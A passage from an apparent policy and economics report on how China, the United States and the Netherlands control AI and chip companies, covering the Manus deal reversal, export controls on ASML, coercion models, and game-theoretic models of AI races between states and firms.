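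Beijing began investigating soon after the announcement. On 27 April 2026, the state planning agency's office that reviews foreign investment for security risks banned the purchase and ordered both companies to undo it. 凤凰网's *Manus：将恢复以独立公司的形式运营* (2026) describes this as the first foreign takeover of an AI company that China had publicly blocked under its investment-review rules. Officials concluded that no conditions could remove the risk.

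Meta complied, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data, while the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced in August that it would become independent again to meet "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". By September its founding team was running it again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

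The Manus case complicates the idea of a home state because the company was legally based in Singapore, but China had the power to stop its sale to Meta. According to 财新网's *新加坡谈Manus* (2026), a Singaporean minister said that the company had broken no local law and that Singapore does not decide whether a technology company may leave its own country. Meta also had reason to obey a Chinese order, since it earned more than $18 billion in 2024 from customers in China, mostly advertisers trying to reach people elsewhere. That is about nine times what it agreed to pay for Manus.

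Beijing also failed to control Manus at first. The company had moved its headquarters and staff abroad before Beijing intervened, and undoing the finished deal took months. Officials have since tried to get earlier warning of such deals. In July the commerce ministry said it would speed up new rules on foreign takeovers, according to 每经网's *商务部：将加快修订出台关于外国投资者并购境内企业的规定* (2026). Since 16 October, companies have had to register certain technology transfers before making them, including those that give a Chinese technology a foreign owner or controller. The ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), applies this requirement even to transfers already under way.

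### Travel limits on AI staff

Employees can also take a company's technology with them when they leave. According to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad. In September, Bloomberg's sources said Beijing had extended this requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. It is unclear how many families this covers, and the sources did not describe a complete travel ban.

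The published law is narrower than the restrictions these reports describe. According to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), rules in force since 15 September let officials stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as covering people officials consider a danger to that security. Neither source describes a requirement for engineers who have done nothing wrong to ask permission for a holiday. If Bloomberg's sources are right, officials are relying on other powers or on pressure through employers.

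Such travel limits make it harder for engineers to take foreign jobs and for companies that sell abroad to send staff there. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports Bloomberg's conclusion that ambitious specialists might have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. If many leave before they become valuable enough for officials to notice, China could lose more talent than it keeps.

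### Open-weight models

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish many of their best models as open weights. Customers who run a model on their own computers need no Chinese chips or servers, which helps developers short of computing power. These customers also don't have to send their data to China. Developers hope free models will build their reputation and later bring in sales of paid services. But a company can decide to keep the weights private once it has a model worth charging for, and in 2025 Alibaba did not release those of its largest model, Qwen3-Max.

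The state gains if foreign companies build their products on Chinese models, because that spreads Chinese technology and takes business from American developers. But American companies can also study and adapt these models, and Beijing cannot recall a model once it is published. China loses little by publishing a model that is well behind the best American ones. The trade-off becomes harder as Chinese models catch up, so the developers' success could cause their interests to diverge from the state's.

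In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). On 16 October, the government published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export it would ban or restrict. The draft would ban exports of models trained on the country's most sensitive data and of agents that serve national defence (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, Global Times, 2026).

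The draft is mild towards most commercial developers. It exempts technology that is already public and promises automatic licences for new open releases. It also excludes access over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Washington did the opposite in June with Anthropic's models. China gives up less control than it may seem to, because officials can still order a developer to cut off foreign customers later.

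A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that a large model could come under the list if it used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, had more than 2 trillion parameters or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. A developer can design a model to stay just below the first two limits, as Nvidia did with its chips, but it can't be sure of the model's ranking in advance. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports the account's claim that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gained the right to publish and license their technology abroad. The claim appeared within a week of the new rule, so registration was quick for these two companies.

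### Published orders and private instructions

| Subject | What Beijing has published | What rests on anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | The July 2025 summons over the H20 | Advice not to buy the H20, customs instructions on the H200, import quotas |
| Manus | The April 2026 decision to ban the purchase | Founders' search for money to buy it back |
| AI staff | Exit rules in force since 15 September 2026 | Approval before trips for some staff and their families |
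| AI models | The registration rule and draft list of October 2026 | The July 2026 talks on limiting foreign access |

Beijing has used published orders mainly to control what leaves China, and private instructions to limit the chips that come in. Officials can reverse a private instruction without admitting that policy has changed, and foreign governments have no text to challenge. Private instructions also make control look tighter or looser than it is. Outsiders who see that a company buys no H200s cannot tell from that alone whether it is following an order, waiting for a better offer or using chips in Malaysia.

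### The conditions for control in China and the United States

Norris's five conditions give a more systematic comparison. *Market structure* helps Beijing control large chip purchases because few companies buy chips on that scale. The United States approved only ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. Officials in Beijing can watch ten buyers, but they have more trouble with smugglers and with the many smaller developers whose staff and models may leave. Washington's main difficulty is the importance of a single company, Nvidia.

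*State unity* is harder to judge. Customs, the internet regulator, the planning agency and the ministries for commerce and industry all have some say over AI companies, but they have different jobs. A ministry that promotes Chinese chips would probably want fewer chip imports than one that promotes AI. Policy on the H200 changed several times in 2026, which could reflect such a dispute or new information about supply. Divisions within the American government are much easier to see because officials argue in public.

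Local governments add to the difficulty because they compete for data centres and tax revenue. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several provinces had offered data centres cheaper electricity if they used domestic chips, after companies complained that those chips used more power. In this case, local officials supported national policy by subsidising companies that complied with it.

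The United States and China are similar on *compatible goals*. Both governments want their companies to lead in AI, but both clash with them over Nvidia chips. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Chinese companies want to buy them, and each government worries about its companies trading with a rival.

China has a clear advantage over the United States in the *reporting relationship* between firms and the state. The Atlantic Council's *Investigating China's economic coercion* describes how the Communist Party places cells inside companies to monitor them, takes part in major decisions through party committees, and gains influence over private companies through partial state ownership. In 2021, a state-backed fund took 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. The American government has a far larger stake in Intel but no board seat, and it has no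 such stake in Nvidia.

The *balance of resources* also favours Beijing. Beijing can damage a company without a long court case. In 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start, and they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following year. In September 2026 regulators were reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over suspicions that they had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. The state is also a large customer. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. But the order doesn't cover data centres that ByteDance funds itself, and officials depend on developers to tell them how well Chinese chips work.

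China's advantages over the United States are therefore greatest in the reporting relationship and resources. Norris's theory gives more weight to market structure and state unity, where China's lead is smaller or uncertain. If the theory is right, party committees and board seats alone are weak evidence of how closely Chinese companies follow policy.

### Tight control or bargaining

Some scholars use the term "CCP Inc." for a system in which the Chinese Communist Party can direct state banks, state-owned companies and, increasingly, private companies towards its goals. James Reilly, a political scientist, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The China Model* that no Chinese company can safely ignore a request from powerful officials. The Manus case supports this view, since even Manus, which had moved abroad, and its American buyer gave way.

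Reilly also argues that China's size gives its leaders severe principal-agent problems. He cites oil and gas pipelines across Myanmar that state-owned companies and Yunnan provincial officials promoted from below, although their value to China's energy security was doubtful. The Atlantic Council says that party command over companies is "not ironclad". It cites research finding that China's state-owned electricity grid company pushed policy in its own favour, and that companies relabelled projects they already wanted as part of the state's Belt and Road programme. Most of this evidence is about state-owned companies and foreign investment, so it can't settle how AI developers behave. But if even state-owned companies can influence policy, private ones with scarce expertise probably can too.

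The two views are partly compatible, because a company may be unable to refuse a direct order and still influence what officials order. The commerce ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing its October draft. The draft was also milder than the limits officials had reportedly discussed in July. Companies may have persuaded officials to soften the limits, or the July talks may have covered only the few models that the draft still restricts.

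The H200 exceptions are weaker evidence of bargaining, because Beijing might have wanted some Nvidia chips for training even if it ignored all lobbying. If several companies did each receive about 10,000 chips, officials seem to have rationed them by a common rule instead of rewarding whoever lobbied best. Records of what each company applied for and received would be a better test, but Beijing has not published any.

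So far, Beijing has been better at blocking particular transactions than at changing what companies want. It undid the sale of Manus and kept most Nvidia H200 chips out of the mainland, but after more than a year of official warnings about Nvidia, China's largest internet companies still ordered millions of its graphics cards.

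## Suppliers in third countries under pressure from a foreign government

Washington can forbid Nvidia to sell a chip to China, but it has less authority over a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines or a Korean company that makes memory. If foreign companies make the sales that American companies can't, a ban can be worse than no restriction, because China still gets much of what it wanted and American companies lose the revenue.

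In the earlier worked example, each chip causes 50 in harm and the firm wants to sell 40 chips. A ban gives up 1,600 in profit to prevent 2,000 in harm. If foreign suppliers replace a share f of the missing chips, the ban prevents only 2,000 × (1 − f), so it leaves the home state worse off than unrestricted sales once f is above 20%. A replacement that is half as good counts as half a chip. A state can avoid this problem only if its firms make something nobody else can make or if it gets the other suppliers to hold back too.

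### ASML's sales to China and the Dutch licences

Export controls keep ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, out of China. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are less precise, but the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has used them to make seven-nanometre chips for Huawei. The Dutch government has restricted DUV sales in steps.

| Date | Dutch decision |
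|---|---|
| September 2023 | Requires a licence to export the more advanced DUV machines |
| Late 2023 | Partly revokes a licence for two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i |
| September 2024 | Extends the licence requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| April 2025 | Adds some measurement and inspection equipment |

Dutch ministers have presented their limits on chip equipment exports as their own decisions. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the trade minister said she had acted for security reasons. But DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the partial withdrawal of ASML's licence in 2023 followed American pressure. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno for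 *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) that the Netherlands agreed to limit its exports only "under significant duress".

By adopting a rule close to the American one in 2024, the Netherlands also regained the power to decide individual export applications. The United States had been licensing exports of the two older models itself, and ASML (2024) announced that it would now apply to the Dutch government instead.

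The first controls may have increased ASML's sales to China. Lind and Mastanduno write that Washington announced its restrictions before its partners did, and that Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile DUV machines. ThePrint reported that Chinese customers would probably account for almost half of ASML's sales in the second half of 2023. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* puts China's share of machine sales at 41% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. Because total machine sales grew, sales to China fell only about a tenth, from roughly €8.9 billion to €8.1 billion.

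ASML expects China to provide around 20% of its total sales in 2026, as Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Demand for AI has more than made up for the decline there. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion and its net profit more than doubled from a year earlier to €5 billion.

American pressure continued in 2026. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, and ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). The MATCH Act, which had not become law by 2 December, would give allies 150 days to comply before the Commerce Department extended American controls, including those on servicing machines, to their companies.

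### TSMC and the Korean memory makers

Washington has dealt more directly with chip manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all have factories in China that need restricted equipment, and the Biden administration gave them waivers to supply those factories with technology below the most advanced level. Korean companies reduced their exports of advanced chips to China to comply with American rules. But as of September 2025, South Korea had not passed similar export controls of its own, according to Lind and Mastanduno.

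These companies have a lot to lose in China. SK Hynix's chairman said that the company would not be able to recover if it gave up the Chinese market.

### Whether to pressure the firm or its government

The United States has therefore worked mainly through the government in the Netherlands and through companies in South Korea. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models the choice between targeting governments and targeting companies.

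Their model has a powerful country, the *hegemon*, and a small open economy with two industries, each made up of many small, identical firms. The hegemon sells an input to both. Industry 1 can't produce without it. Industry 2 can also use an alternative from the hegemon's rival, such as Huawei network equipment, and the alternative becomes more productive as more of the industry adopts it. Each unit of the alternative that industry 2 uses reduces the hegemon's security by δ.

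The hegemon threatens to withhold its input unless the target makes a payment, uses less of the alternative, or both. If it pressures firms directly, it cuts off only those that refuse, whereas if it pressures their government and the government refuses, it cuts off the whole country.

A target gives in only if refusing would cost it at least as much. Let Π₁ and Π₂ be the profits that the two industries earn from the hegemon's input, and T₁ and T₂ the payments it demands. X is the most of the alternative that industry 2 can use, x is the amount the hegemon allows, and v(x) is the profit on each unit when the industry uses x. In simplified notation, the participation constraints for firms are

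T₁ ≤ Π₁

T₂ + v(x)(X − x) ≤ Π₂

and the participation constraint for the government is

T₁ + T₂ + [v(X)X − v(x)x] ≤ Π₁ + Π₂

The left side of each is what the target would lose by giving in, and the right side is what it would lose if the hegemon carried out its threat.

A small firm in industry 2 assumes that its own choice won't affect how many others use the alternative. Once the others have given it up, the alternative is worth only v(x) per unit, so refusing looks unattractive. The government knows that if it refuses, the whole industry will return to the alternative and raise its value to v(X). The hegemon therefore gains by pressing firms rather than the government, because each firm ignores how its compliance affects the others.

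By pressing the government rather than individual firms, the hegemon can combine its threats across industries. Suppose industry 1 depends heavily on the hegemon's input and industry 2 hardly needs it. If the hegemon pressed the firms directly, it could extract payments from industry 1 but do little to change what industry 2 buys. A government that fears for industry 1, however, can order industry 2 to stop using the alternative.

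In this illustration, industry 2 can use up to 10 units of the alternative. Each unit used earns 10 if the industry uses all 10 units and 6 if it uses fewer, and each causes the hegemon 20 in harm. The hegemon's payoff is the payments it collects minus the total harm.

| | Industry 2 depends more on the hegemon | Industry 1 depends more on the hegemon |
|---|---|---|
| Industry 1's profit from the hegemon's input | 20 | 90 |
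| Industry 2's profit from the hegemon's input | 60 | 30 |
| Alternative still in use after pressing firms | 0 | 5 |
| Alternative still in use after pressing the government | 3.3 | 0 |
| Hegemon's payoff from pressing firms | 20 | −10 |
| Hegemon's payoff from pressing the government | −67 | 20 |

In the first case, industry 2's firms put their loss from giving up the alternative at 60, exactly what they would lose by refusing. The government puts the loss at 100, but the hegemon can threaten it with a loss of only 80. In the second case, the hegemon can collect 90 from industry 1's firms but can only halve the use of the alternative. It does better by pressing the government, which brings a payment of only 20 but eliminates the alternative.

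The hegemon prefers to press firms when industry 2 earns a lot from its input, when industry 1 earns little, or when the alternative gains a lot from wide adoption or does little harm. In the second case, it would switch to pressing firms if the harm per unit fell below 14, because industry 1's payments would then be worth more than eliminating the alternative.

The model assumes that the small state is passive while the hegemon presses its firms. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption matters, because a government that expected pressure could prepare for it. Suppose the small state in the first case had helped industry 2 find substitutes, so that it earned only 30 from the hegemon's input. Pressing firms would then leave 5 units of the alternative in use, and the hegemon's payoff would fall from 20 to −80.

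The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said he would ask Washington not to enforce the MATCH Act if it passed, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026). *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that cites Reuters, adds that the Dutch would consider countermeasures with the European Union. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

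### How well the model fits ASML

Clayton and colleagues open their paper with ASML, but the company differs from the firms in their model. It is one large firm, so the United States can't play it off against other Dutch makers of lithography machines. ASML also relies on American subsystems, so Washington can make a strong direct threat against it. In the model, such a threat is a reason to press the firm itself, but Washington has worked largely through the Dutch government.

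One possible explanation is that a Dutch ban would give ASML a legal reason to refuse its customers and would also bind any other Dutch supplier, neither of which an American threat can do. Washington has asked ASML to stop servicing machines in China, which would break the company's contracts, as Lind and Mastanduno note.

One firm's compliance can make other firms more willing to comply or less willing. When a firm gives up Huawei equipment, the equipment becomes less useful to everyone else, so they have less reason to keep it. But when a supplier stops selling to China, its Chinese customers will pay more to the remaining suppliers, who are then more tempted to refuse. Clayton and colleagues point out that the hegemon loses power when one firm's compliance makes others less willing to comply. Backfilling, in which other suppliers replace the lost sales, therefore weakens the case for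 pressing suppliers one by one.

### How a ban brings in new suppliers

Some of the firms that replace the lost supply may start making the product only after the ban begins. Park (2021), in *A Model of the Chip War*, bases a model of this possibility on Japan's 2019 restrictions on sales of chipmaking materials to South Korea. Japan had dominated the supply of these materials, but Korean companies found new suppliers.

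One leading firm supplies an input to two competing manufacturers. Two other firms could make a lower-quality version but would have to pay to improve it.

1. Before the ban, the leader keeps the others out. Whatever they offer a customer, it can offer a slightly better deal.
2. The leader's government then bans sales to one of the manufacturers. The leader can no longer make a better offer, so the manufacturer and a new supplier invest together. The supplier improves its product, and the manufacturer adapts its factory to the lower quality.
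3. When the ban ends, the new supplier is still there, and the leader has to compete with it. The leader loses all its profit from the banned customer and some of its profit from the other one, because the second manufacturer can also threaten to switch.

Production costs nothing in the model, so competition eventually drives the price to zero. The manufacturer then earns four to nine times as much as it did under the monopoly. The real gain would be much smaller, since chip materials and machines are expensive to make.

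A longer ban can make the problem worse. Suppose a new supplier has to spend 300 on improvements and would earn 60 a year from the banned customer. Under a two-year ban it would earn only 120, and the leader may then win the customer back. Under a six-year ban it would earn 360, which is more than the improvements cost.

If the leader shares its profits with the potential entrants and they all stay out of the market, the target loses all its profit for as long as the ban lasts. But this requires nearly complete cooperation, because the target gains from the ban if even two capable suppliers are free to compete for its business. Park adds that the home country loses trade, has to pay countries that give up profitable sales, and faces greater political tension.

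The model leaves out some things that favour the leader. It includes no other customers for the leader to turn to, whereas ASML's sales rose while China's share of them fell. It also includes no security benefit to the government that could offset the lost profit. Economies of scale can protect a leader that keeps its customers, but they can also help a new supplier once a ban guarantees it orders.

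EUV machines fit the case in which the ban succeeds, because only ASML can make them so far. But the most determined potential entrants are in China, where Washington can neither pay nor threaten them into holding back. Lind and Mastanduno report that Huawei is investing in a research centre with 30,000 employees to develop lithography machines and has recruited former ASML staff. If such a project succeeds, the ban will fail even if all the allies cooperate fully.

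### What happened under CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, coordinated Western restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and, later, Australia. They met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of banned technology, but CoCom was an informal agreement, not a treaty.

Cooperation within CoCom was far from complete. During the 1970s its members, including the United States, requested thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance.

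In the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, one supplier's breach encouraged another's, as the logic of backfilling predicts. Toshiba had at first refused to sell its milling machines to Soviet buyers, but it changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling them similar equipment.

Even so, the controls probably delayed Soviet progress. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Lind and Mastanduno think the main obstacle for the Soviet Union was its economy, which was bad at absorbing and spreading the technology it obtained.

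CoCom therefore supports only part of Park's argument. Incomplete cooperation let a great deal of technology through, but the controls could still delay the Soviet Union, which may be all a government wants. CoCom is weaker evidence on whether a ban creates lasting competitors, because the Soviet Union got much of the technology through its intelligence services rather than from new suppliers. Park's mechanism is more likely to work in China, where companies compete, attract investment and are good at improving the technology they obtain.

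Cooperation was also easier during the Cold War. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, and most members saw the Soviet Union as a direct military threat. China, by contrast, is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it poses no direct threat to the Netherlands.

### What cooperation has cost

The usual compensation has been permission to keep some of the sales. CoCom's exceptions allowed this for its members, and the American waivers allowed it for TSMC and the Korean companies. Such permission costs the hegemon no money, but each exemption lets some restricted technology through.

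Paying in cash would be expensive. China's expected 20% share of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026 would be about €2.3 billion. If those sales were as profitable as the rest, losing them would reduce ASML's profit by about €1 billion a quarter, or €4 billion a year. The loss would be smaller if customers elsewhere bought the same machines, and larger if a protected Chinese competitor later took business from ASML in other countries.

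Washington has relied more on threats. The United States claims authority over foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology, and the Biden administration warned allies that it might use this power if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept supplying China with advanced technology. That threat helped to produce the Dutch controls, but carrying out such a threat is riskier. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts, and the sanctions barely affected the Soviet Union.

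Foreign companies can also escape American rules by no longer using American parts. In an example Lind and Mastanduno cite, restrictions on satellite technology led foreign companies to do this, and the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005. Replacing its American subsystems would be slow and difficult for ASML, but the MATCH Act would give it more reason to try.

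China can threaten the same governments. It has told South Korea not to send American military contractors equipment that relies on Chinese rare earths. When the Dutch government briefly took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, the dispute halted exports of those chips from China and threatened car production, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026). Exports resumed only after Trump and Xi held trade talks in October 2025. Dutch ministers deciding on ASML's licences have to consider whether Beijing would do something similar.

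## What changes in models of an AI race when firms are separate players

Economists who study trade and coercion usually give governments and firms different aims, but most formal models of an AI race don't. In these models, players compete to build more capable AI first, and a player that takes more care over safety may fall behind. The players are states in some models and firms in others, and very few models include both.

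### Races between states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful thinking. If people keep control of the AI, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If people lose control, both states get −C. The chance of losing control is 15% if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused.

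Racing improves a state's chance of winning, especially when σ is low. The paper calls σ technological uncertainty, and in the formulas it measures how far luck decides the winner. Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. It will keep to a pause that its rival also keeps if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))(1 − P) − 1

It will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)(1 − P) − 1

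In both formulas, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For two evenly matched states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if C is above 8.9. In between, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. If σ is 0.2, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a pause is easier to sustain.

An uneven race can end differently. If one state has an 88% chance of winning and C is 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

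In this model, one of the two states still wins when both pause, so a pause means developing superintelligence with full safety. A moratorium expected to be permanent would need different payoffs. The thresholds also show why it matters that the paper, as it acknowledges, leaves out domestic politics. If two evenly matched governments put C at 3, that is high enough for both to keep a mutual pause. But a firm that can't lose more than its own value might put C at 1, and it would then race if the decision were its own.

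Other models of races between states make the same simplification. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each country values its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. This is Grieco's relative-gains formula on a different scale, with ψ equal to k/(1 + k). Competition then drives safety below the level that is best for the world. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning by more.

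### Races between firms

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead competing American developers, soon supported the idea. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

Its two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from a speed of zero to a maximum of one. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between zero and one. Firm i's profit at each moment is

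πᵢ = e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. Profit rises with the firm's own capability and falls with its rival's, and α is larger than β. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster may occur that ends both firms' profits for good.

The outcome depends on λ, the constant risk of disaster that would make racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual risk, which may be rising.

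| Risk of disaster, λ | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | What can be stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

Pacing means developing no faster than safety research allows. In the middle range, both firms would earn more by pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. Each has to expect the other to respond.

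Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm's internal models may be more capable than its released ones, and the longer its rival takes to notice the cheating, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build. With the values in the table, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of 0.75, pacing lasts only if the delay in noticing is below about 0.27 in the model's units of time. If the risk is 0.6, the limit drops to about 0.09.

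The paper suggests that its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But replacing the firms with states would change the problem in two ways. First, the firms count only their own lost profits from a disaster, whereas a government would presumably count its citizens' losses too, which makes pacing easier. Second, a government may not know what its own firms have built. The rival government would have to discover hidden models after the home government does, or independently of it, and this could take much longer than it would between two firms in the same city.

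An agreement among American developers would also leave out Chinese ones. In another model of firms, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and others, more competitors can make a race riskier, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead a firm to release a model too early, to gain an advantage over its rival, or too late, because it wants to learn from its rival's release. The paper treats governments as regulators, not as competitors.

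### Firms under one government

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, place a principal above several competing developers. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its expected payoff is

u = Sq − (1 − S)d − rX

Here q is a developer's chance of winning, S is the chance that no developer causes a disaster, and d is the developer's loss if any of them causes one. The developer buys X units of computing power at price r. The principal wants a high S and can change r.

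A higher price makes identical developers safer only if more capable systems are sufficiently harder to keep safe. In that case, they cut performance by enough to offset their cuts to safety. If the principal can charge developers different prices, a large enough subsidy to one of them can bring the risk of disaster close to zero, because that developer wins easily and can afford to spend heavily on safety.

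That second result depends on there being a single principal. If two rival governments gave equal subsidies to their developers, neither developer would pull ahead, but computing power would become cheaper for both. That makes a disaster more likely under the conditions where a higher price would have reduced the risk. Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate too little because they want to outcompete their rivals, but they don't include a second government in the model.

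Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold do combine the two levels. In their "local" game, a government decides whether to regulate AI, and companies decide whether to comply, evade the rules or leave. In the "global" game, several governments compete for investment, and companies play them off against each other. But their framework describes regulation in general and does not model a race towards a shared catastrophe. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models users, AI developers and regulators, and describes competition between regulatory blocs as an essential extension.

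### A deal that a firm can break

The following numbers illustrate how treating firms as separate players can change a model. Suppose two states agree to restrain their AI development. Each earns 3 per round while both keep the deal and 2 per round if both race. A state that races alone earns 4 for one round, after which both race permanently.

The discount factor is the value a state puts today on one unit of next round's payoff. At 0.6, keeping the deal is worth

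3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5

and breaking it is worth

4 + 0.6 × 2/(1 − 0.6) = 7

Both states therefore keep the deal. They would do so at any discount factor of at least 0.5.

Now suppose that in each round there is a probability e that some firm breaches the deal against its government's wishes. The breach doesn't change that round's payoffs, but any breach ends the deal. The states now keep it only if

0.6(1 − e) ≥ 0.5

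so restraint fails once e exceeds one in six. Both governments want the same things as before. They give up on restraint because they expect a firm to end it soon anyway, and it pays to race first.

The number of firms can determine whether the deal holds. If four firms each have an independent 4% chance of a breach, e is about 15% and the deal holds. With ten such firms, e is about 34% and it fails.

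Inspections can restore the deal if they prevent enough breaches without lowering the states' payoffs too much. If they cut e from 25% to 5%, restraint holds again as long as they reduce each state's payoff by no more than 0.14 per round. Inspections that only detect breaches afterwards help less, because the deal ends either way.

The states could also forgive some breaches. This works if a rival can tell a disobedient firm from a dishonest government. Otherwise, a government can race and blame a firm in the hope of being forgiven.

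| Share of breaches forgiven | Highest e if the rival can tell who broke the deal | Highest e if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 13.0% |
| 25% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 33.3% | Restraint fails even at zero |

Forgiving a breach without good evidence about who was responsible therefore makes the deal more fragile. So does punishing a breach with a few rounds of racing and then resuming restraint. With these numbers, the punishment has to last at least three rounds to deter a government that can blame its firms.

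Verification has to establish whether someone trained a forbidden model, whether the government knew, and whether it tried to prevent the training. Outsiders can't observe much of what a government knew or did, so it may struggle to prove its innocence even if it did everything it could.

Independent firms can also make restraint easier. Suppose a government decides to break the deal, but there is a 25% chance that its developers refuse, in which case it earns only 3 that round. The rival learns of the attempt and starts racing. Breaking the deal is now less attractive, so restraint survives until e reaches about 29%. A firm like Anthropic, which has refused some of its government's requests, could in principle have this effect. A model that treats the state as one player leaves out both cheating and refusal by firms.

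### Role-play with human players

Formal models don't show how often firms would breach a deal. Role-play exercises offer some evidence, since different people play the states and the firms. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version of one such exercise, in which participants played leaders in the US and Chinese governments, Alphabet and Tencent. It cites research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted real decisions better than experts who only tried to imagine the other side's position.

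The game became *Intelligence Rising*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams negotiate and then commit to actions, some of them secret. A facilitator then announces the results, many of which are decided by dice rolls.

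Blocs usually formed along national lines. The Chinese government and its company often behaved as one player, even though the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. American companies generally sided with their government but often wanted favourable treatment in return. They also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

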